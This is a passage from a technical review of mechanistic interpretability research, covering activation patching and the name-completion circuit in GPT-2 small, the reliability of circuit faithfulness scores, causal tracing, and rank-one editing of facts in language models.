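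This is compatible with the distinction between Clock and Pizza, because the shared description covers which inputs activate the units and how frequencies combine, but not whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes that difference as adding angles versus adding vectors. Predicting what happens when only one circle remains requires knowing which operation a network uses. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn. It may also cover some of the networks without circular embeddings, because some of their embeddings resemble Lissajous curves, which are combinations of waves.

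How regular the weights look also depends on the mathematics used to examine them. Earlier work found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the embedding of a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies when the inputs are numbered by their exponents as powers of a fixed base. This numbering turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

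### Why these networks could be understood

Researchers knew in advance what the networks were supposed to compute and could draw on existing group theory, so they had an idea of which patterns to look for. They still missed the pattern in multiplication at first. When nobody knows a task's structure, researchers have no such guide to the right coordinates.

The researchers could also test all 12,769 sums, so an average over them has no sampling error and there are no untested exceptions. The inputs held back from training are also unusually easy to specify. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that in the S₅ task they contain only new combinations of familiar elements, so success on them requires the rule.

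Finally, each network had one hidden layer or little more and performed a single task, so researchers could multiply the network's matrices together and inspect the results. Nanda and colleagues still had to do a lot of manual work. Exhaustive searches of even smaller networks have found many explanations that pass the same tests, so a small network does not guarantee a unique explanation.

Proofs become harder as networks grow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small, patternless deviations from the idealised network as the main obstacle. A proof has to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst cases accumulate from one step of the computation to the next.

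## The attention heads that complete a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It learned from ordinary web text, so no existing theory indicates what its parts should compute. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

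"Interpretability in the Wild" filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) for each sentence. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

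### The circuit

Wang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads and finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. They sort the heads into seven classes, one of which is the "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject, John. A head "attends to" a position when it reads information from there.

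| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Find the word after the first "John", which also gives the position |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Collect this position and steer the name movers away from it |
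| Name mover heads | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with different position information. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from intervening on the S-inhibition heads. It was less than 8% when the replacement sentences had different names in the same positions.

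The name movers' weights provide separate evidence that these heads copy the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues passed the activations for various names directly through each name mover's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

If the model completes the name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This confirms that repetition matters but is little evidence of which heads detect it, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could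 have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

### Activation patching step by step

Most of the evidence for the circuit comes from activation patching and related methods. To test a single head h:

1. Run the model on a sentence x and record the logit difference, LD(x).
2. Run it on another sentence x′ and save the head's output, h(x′).
3. Run it on x again with the head's output replaced by h(x′), and let all later layers recalculate.
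4. Subtract the original logit difference from the new one.

The patch changes the logit difference (LD) by LD(x | do(h = h(x′))) − LD(x). If the logit difference falls from 3.6 to 0.9, the patch has removed 75% of it. The estimand is the average of this effect over many pairs of sentences, so it depends on how the experimenter chooses the replacement sentence x′.

| Replacement for the head's output | What changes | Question |
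|---|---|---|
| Output for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Order of the names | Does the head carry information about position? |
| Output for a sentence with three unrelated names | The names, and the fact that one is repeated | Does it carry anything that distinguishes the two names? |
| Average output over many three-name sentences | The same, without relying on one replacement sentence | The same |
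| Zero | Everything, including the fact that a name should come next | Does the model need this head's output at all? |

Wang and colleagues mostly removed heads by mean ablation, the third option, with a separate average for each template. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's usual average output.

The choice can determine whether a component belongs to the circuit, even when researchers know exactly how the network works. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one connection only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input. Patching in the connection's value from another input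 therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection belongs to the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task.

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the metric. If a patch raises the logits of both names by 2, the logit difference stays the same, although both names become more likely relative to all other words. A patch can also halve the logit difference in every sentence without changing which name has the higher logit.

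Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including whatever later heads do with its output. To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen paths. They began with the paths to the model's output that do not pass through other heads. Patching three heads along these paths sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued backward in the same way.

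### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the name, and that the logit difference is 3 whenever at least one of them does.

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

An experimenter who removes either head A or head B will conclude that neither matters, but removing both destroys the behaviour. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Removing A has an effect of 0 if B is present and −3 if B is absent, so "the effect of A" is not a well-defined estimand until the experimenter specifies what happens to B.

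Two mechanisms can produce this table. Both heads may always supply the name, with a later layer limiting their combined effect, or A may supply it while B does nothing until A is removed. Removing one head at a time can't distinguish these mechanisms, but measuring direct contributions to the output in the intact network can, because B contributes there only under the first mechanism.

GPT-2 small has something close to the second mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching without the name movers, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers even before the removal, so working heads and backups are not sharply distinct.

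### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit with three scores. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the model with all heads outside the circuit mean-ablated.

Faithfulness compares the circuit's logit difference, F(C), with the full model's, F(M). F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit also kept all of the model's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary hidden units between the attention layers. The model could not do the task with every MLP layer after the first removed, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

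A circuit can pass the faithfulness test even if it lacks a backup head. In the example above, a circuit containing only A has a logit difference of 3, just like the full model. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model, and compares F(C∖K) with F(M∖K). If K contains only A, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, which shows that the circuit is missing B.

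The minimality test is whether each head in the circuit matters after some other set of heads is removed. In the example, A passes because removing it has an effect once B is gone.

The real circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or entire classes. Its 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so they also used a greedy search for the sets on which it did worst. The search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. All heads passed the minimality test, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

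A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it did worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, as expected if the model uses heads that the smaller circuit leaves out.

### Self-repair in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout. They regard this as disproving the suggestion, but it shows only that dropout isn't necessary for the behaviour. Dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

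McGrath and colleagues compared two effects of removing a layer, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is the change in the leading answer's logit if all other layers keep their original outputs, and the total effect is the change when later layers can respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

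Part of the reason is that later attention layers compensated. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that supported the answer was removed. Only the attention layers' response resembles that of a backup head. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

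In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 1.0 would therefore appear to contribute only 0.3 in an ordinary ablation experiment. A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and ranking components by that effect can put those the network compensates for most near the bottom.

### The dispute over patching a direction

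Researchers can also patch only part of a layer's activations. Patching along one direction replaces one weighted sum of the activations and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can have the intended effect even if the model does not normally use that direction.

The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first unit cannot affect the output. The second could but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

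Patching the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the sum from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase of 4 equally between the two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The sum differs between the two inputs because of the first unit, but the patch changes the output through the second unit, which is normally inactive.

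Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. Here, the desired effect was to make the model act as if the two names were in the opposite order. They applied the method to the hidden units of MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but has no important role in the circuit. For comparison, they also applied it to the residual stream after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, so all information about the order of the names that has reached the last word by that layer must pass through it.

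| Reduction in logit difference | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Patch along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later computation cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patch the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher than the correct one on average. For the residual stream, "cannot read" refers only to the name movers, because other heads can read the part that the name movers cannot.

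When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP layer's direction that cannot influence the output, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole layer slightly favored the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. In another control, they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. So the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about names. They report the same pattern for stored facts.

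In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

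The objection to the definition has some merit in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates lets the combined direction take over the third unit's role, so it's partly a matter of convention which of the two is "really" in use. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which makes the convention harder to defend. The evidence would also fit if the MLP layer contained two directions that both carry the position but cancel each other, and the patch changed only one. Patching the whole layer can't rule this out, since it would have no effect in either case. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs.

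The patch changes the output, so this direction can influence the model. Showing that the model normally uses it to represent position requires further evidence, such as which earlier heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues provided this evidence for the direction they found in the residual stream by showing that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

### How the faithfulness score depends on the test

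The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% also depends on experimental choices. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small variations:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores.
- Replacing outputs with those from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at all word positions, instead of only those outside the circuit, gave lower scores.
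- Including more sentences in the average gave higher scores.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions. Ablating exactly what this description leaves out gave a median score well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model does. A score of 150% matches the full model no better than a score of 50%.

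The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Averaging the two percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second also gives substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

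Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Those extremes are weak evidence about the circuit, because the percentage becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 100% can combine sentences where the circuit is too weak with others where it is too strong.

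### Variation between sentences, datasets and settings

Statistical tests can show whether a score might be due to chance. In 2024, Shi and colleagues introduced hypothesis tests for the faithfulness of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that these tests take the circuit as fixed. They do not show whether other data would have led researchers to a different circuit.

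Méloux and colleagues studied this question for automated methods, which score every connection (edge) and keep the best. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 with a billion parameters each. The tasks were completing names, making verbs agree with nouns, and completing a year with a later one.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied across inputs, typically with a standard deviation of about half the mean. When the effects were instead estimated from gradients, a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

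The average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent sentences are enough to estimate the mean to within about 10%. But choosing which edges belong to a circuit requires a cutoff, and a slight change in the data can put edges with similar averages on different sides of it.

Méloux and colleagues varied the data and repeated the whole procedure to see how much the circuits change. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

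| Change in the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same inputs with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Use new datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits of 100 edges share about 72 of them. Resampling probably gave the lowest overlap because each resample leaves out about 37% of the original inputs and repeats others. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the verb task had no paraphrases.

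Changing the method's settings had larger effects. On the year task, two settings applied to the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three. Their errors, 19% and 20%, were too close to favour either circuit. On the name task, circuits of nine and six edges shared only one, but both disagreed with the full model on 69% of the sentences. This small overlap shows little about the stability of good explanations, because neither circuit explains the behaviour.

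Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Non-identifiability would produce such instability, but noise and poor approximations can too. Their figures also don't measure the stability of the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand, with separate experiments on each class of head.

### Certified circuits and the limits of their guarantee

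Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy that works with any automated discovery method:

1. Delete each sentence from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining sentences.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, reject it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

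The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one sentence, and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

Edits can affect a run only if at least one edited sentence survives the deletion. All r edited sentences are deleted with probability pʳ, so the edits can change an edge's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ, which gives the formula. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings used for images, one edit can lower a share of 95% to 55% at worst. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so r = 1. Setting p to 0.99 gives r = 59, but then each run uses only about one sentence in a hundred.

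On the name task in GPT-2 small, certified circuits needed 12.9% of the edges to choose the correct name every time, while the same discovery method without certification needed 30%. On sentences unlike those used for discovery, the best certified circuit was 100% accurate with 48.7% of the edges, while the best uncertified circuit was 99% accurate with 80%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best combination, which may overstate the advantage in normal use. Choosing the correct name is also a looser standard than matching the model's logit difference.

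Their theorem states that the decision about each certified edge stays the same for every dataset within r edits, which seems stronger than the formula supports. Suppose the discovery method includes an edge unless one particular sentence is in the data. If the dataset lacks that sentence, the edge appears in every run. Adding the sentence lowers the edge's share of runs to 60% when p = 0.6. That is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so repeating the certification would leave the edge out. The formula does guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that a certified edge keeps its majority.

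The guarantee also does not cover changes to the discovery method, ablation or metric, any of which could lead to a different certified circuit. A certified circuit can be incomplete. If heads A and B can each supply the name and the discovery method always selects only A, the certified circuit will omit B, however many times the researchers resample the sentences.

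## Locating and editing facts in the weights of language models

To complete a sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small only has to copy a name that is already there. Nothing in "The Space Needle is in downtown" indicates that the next word should be "Seattle", so a model that gets this right must be drawing on its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the weights responsible in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Their argument has three steps:

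1. Restoring activations in certain layers restores the correct answer.
2. The weights of those layers therefore store the fact.
3. Anyone who wants to change the fact should therefore edit those weights.

Researchers also often argue in reverse, and take a successful edit as evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues call their method causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model:

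1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which removes much of the information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter resets the activation at one layer and one word to its clean value and lets all later layers recalculate.

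If P is the probability of the correct answer, the total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), and the indirect effect of the restored activation is P(restored) − P(corrupted).

The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Restoring the residual stream at the last word of the subject raised this probability by up to 8.7 percentage points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring activations just before the answer also raised it, as expected, but the peak at the subject was a new finding. MLP layers seemed to matter most at the subject, where restoring their outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

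Those last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. Tracing can therefore identify a broad region of the network but not a single layer. The pattern is also an average over facts. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The measured effect depends on the strength of the noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With noise a third as strong, the clean and corrupted runs were too similar to compare.

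### The rank-one edit

An MLP layer computes a list of hidden activations, k, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values, in which the key k represents a subject and the value Wk represents what the model has learned about that subject.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The edit needs a key k\* for the subject and a new value v\*. For the key, Meng and colleagues average the hidden activations at the subject's last word over 50 random opening texts. For the value, they search for an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". They then replace W with the matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v\* for k\* and keeps the other stored pairs as accurate as possible, measured by squared error:

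Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. The first component of the output favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (1, 0). The matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it returns (1, 0), or "Seattle", for both landmarks. The new value for the Space Needle is (0, 1), or "Paris".

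1. Summing kkᵀ over the two keys gives C the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹ the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).
2. C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.
3. The difference v\* − Wk\* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−1, 1).
4. The update has rows (0, −1) and (0, 1), which gives Ŵ the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

The edited matrix returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle and still returns (1, 0) for the market. Without C⁻¹, the edit would have changed the market's output to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Seattle and Paris. The full formula preserves outputs only for keys included in C. If a third Seattle landmark had the key (1, 0.5) and was not included in C, its output would still change to (0.5, 0.5).

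Meng and colleagues tested the method by making 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, using false statements from their CounterFact dataset. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases for the edited wording and in 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

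### Comparing tracing and editing for each fact

That agreement is between averages. It doesn't show that tracing a particular fact helps anyone edit it, which is the question in Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they applied ROME at nine different layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

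(P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before)).

The table shows how much of the variation in this score a linear regression could explain.

| Information available to the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, larger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits to layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

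A ceiling effect explains part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so little variation remained within most layers for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight could change, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left plenty of variation for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and paraphrases, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

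Tracing helped most when the editing problem resembled tracing, with the model trained to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Even then it added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Where the argument fails

The restored answers were measured, but neither conclusion drawn from them necessarily follows. A hypothetical three-layer model answers "Seattle" if a running total ends above zero and "Paris" if it ends below. For the Space Needle, layer 1 adds 4, and layers 2 and 3 add nothing. Noise in the subject reduces layer 1's contribution to 0.

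Resetting the running total after layer 2 to its clean value of 4 restores the answer, although layer 2's weights contribute nothing. So a large effect from restoring the residual stream shows that information passes through that point, not that the nearest weights supplied it. Restoring only what a layer adds gives better evidence, and in this example it correctly identifies layer 1. Meng and colleagues partly did this by restoring MLP outputs separately. They also found that restoring the residual stream in early layers lost its effect when they froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This supports a role for middle MLP layers in general, though the inputs to those layers already include what earlier layers computed.

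Even if we have correctly located where a fact is stored, we cannot infer from this where an edit will work. In the example, we can change layer 3 so that it adds −8 whenever the subject is the Space Needle. The total becomes −4 and the answer becomes "Paris", even though layer 3 has a tracing effect of zero.

Tracing and editing have different estimands. Tracing keeps the weights fixed and measures how a layer's usual output affects the answer, while editing tests whether some change to a layer's weights produces a new answer. ROME's formula makes Ŵk\* equal v\* for any original W, even one that is all zeros. Success depends on whether later layers turn v\* into "Paris", so an edit can succeed even if the layer stored nothing about the Space Needle beforehand.

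Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of those layers can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

A rank-one edit adds (b·x)a to a layer's output, where x is the vector of hidden activations. The change is always along one direction, a, and its size depends on one weighted sum of x, much as in a patch along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's rank-one edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the activations along one direction and leaving the weights alone. The imitation relied on a component of x that the layer's output matrix normally maps to zero. When they removed this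 component, the success score fell below 0.001.

The imitation thus works in the same way as the patch they had called an illusion in the name task. They therefore expect working edits to exist in most MLP layers between the components that pass a fact along. They don't consider this a defect of editing, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit where the fact was stored.

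### Edits at randomly chosen heads

A successful edit might still be evidence of location if the same edit failed everywhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a stored fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones.

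When Wang and Veitch applied the same procedure to random sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This initially suggested that location matters a great deal. But the vectors for other heads may be poor ones, because the procedure calculates them from the same activations it uses to choose the heads.

Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 selected heads, and about as well as editing all heads together. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the edit of all heads, though none of the five heads had activations that distinguished true from false answers especially well. If this small sample is representative, roughly 200 heads in the model could each be edited alone to the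 same effect.

They conclude that the success of a localised edit is by itself little or no evidence of location. They tested only one model and one behaviour, truthfulness, which could be more spread out in the weights than a fact such as where the Space Needle is. But their control applies more widely. An edit can support a claim about location only if equally well-optimised edits of the same size do worse elsewhere. Hase and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison between layers for facts, and ROME succeeded at nearly every layer.

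How much this matters depends on why someone wants to locate the behaviour. Editing any head that works may be enough to make a model more truthful, but someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs to know that it can't change without involving those heads.

### Replies in defence of localisation

Hase and colleagues still see some use in causal tracing. It measures where information about a subject passes through the network, and it drew attention to the subject's last word, where ROME works better on average than at other words. They point out that this evidence about words also consists of averages. On their view, locating a fact and editing it are separate goals, and success at one does not validate the other.

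A different reply is that tracing measures the wrong thing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only effects on the output may favour the later components, and editing those can leave the old fact in place, so the model may still give it when the question is worded differently.

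One of their datasets pairs 1,567 athletes with their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components with the same number of parameters, and the whole model.

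Guo and colleagues used harder tests than checking whether the model repeats the edited sentence. They asked multiple-choice questions, and they retrained the edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts to see whether the true answers for the other half came back. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers held up best. Edits guided by output effects were often no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found. So the location of an edit can affect how thoroughly it replaces a fact, even if it hardly affects whether the model repeats the new answer. The method requires a lot of manual analysis, and the classifiers only work for facts that fall into a few categories, such as sports.

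The usefulness of tracing also seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effects had already declined. Three ways of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so the paper attributes the gap to the difference between locating and editing facts, not to a flaw in tracing.

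Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, does so for six models while acknowledging that the selected weights "do not store facts in isolation". *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which examines failures of AI agents, looked for a measurement that takes little compute and predicts whether a localised edit would work better than training the model to imitate corrections, but found none.

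### How edited models perform under stricter tests

The near-perfect scores of 2022 came from lenient tests. Meng and colleagues counted a CounterFact edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) requires the new answer to be the most probable of all.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, identify a more serious problem, called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer to a question about Grete Stern's husband is "Horacio Coppola", but the edited model would start its answer with "Hans". A test with teacher forcing marks the first word as wrong, then supplies "Horacio" and has the model predict the next word. If the model now produces "Coppola", it gets half the credit for an answer it would not have given. Such tests also cut the output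 to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything false the model would have added.

Yang and colleagues compared this practice with a realistic test, in which the model writes its own answer and another language model judges it. They used two older datasets and QAEdit, a new one built from ordinary question-answering collections. The table gives the success rate (%) of a corrected version of ROME on Llama-3-8b, with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model.

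| Dataset | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Rephrased question, usual test | Rephrased question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| ZsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 78.9 |
| QAEdit | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |

Six editing methods tested on Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5% success on QAEdit, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME did better than that average, scoring 58.5%, while another method scored only 1.2%. The weakest methods often produced the right answer and then continued with something wrong.

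Edited models also handle related statements poorly. Meng and colleagues noted that an edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as a landmark of Seattle. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models largely ignore negation. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model also tends to produce "English" when the prompt states that her mother tongue "is not".

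ROME's design makes errors with negation unsurprising. The edited layer acts at the last word of the subject. The model processes text from left to right, so the layer adds the same vector whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and only later layers can take the negation into account. Unedited models can mishandle negation too, so a fair test would compare the edited fact with facts the model learned in training.

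Yang and colleagues found that single edits had few side effects on unrelated questions, but they cite several studies in which editing significantly damaged a model's other abilities. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the average success rate under realistic testing fell to about 10%. Meng and colleagues offered ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a way to keep a model up to date.

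## One small network with many valid explanations, and explanations of random networks

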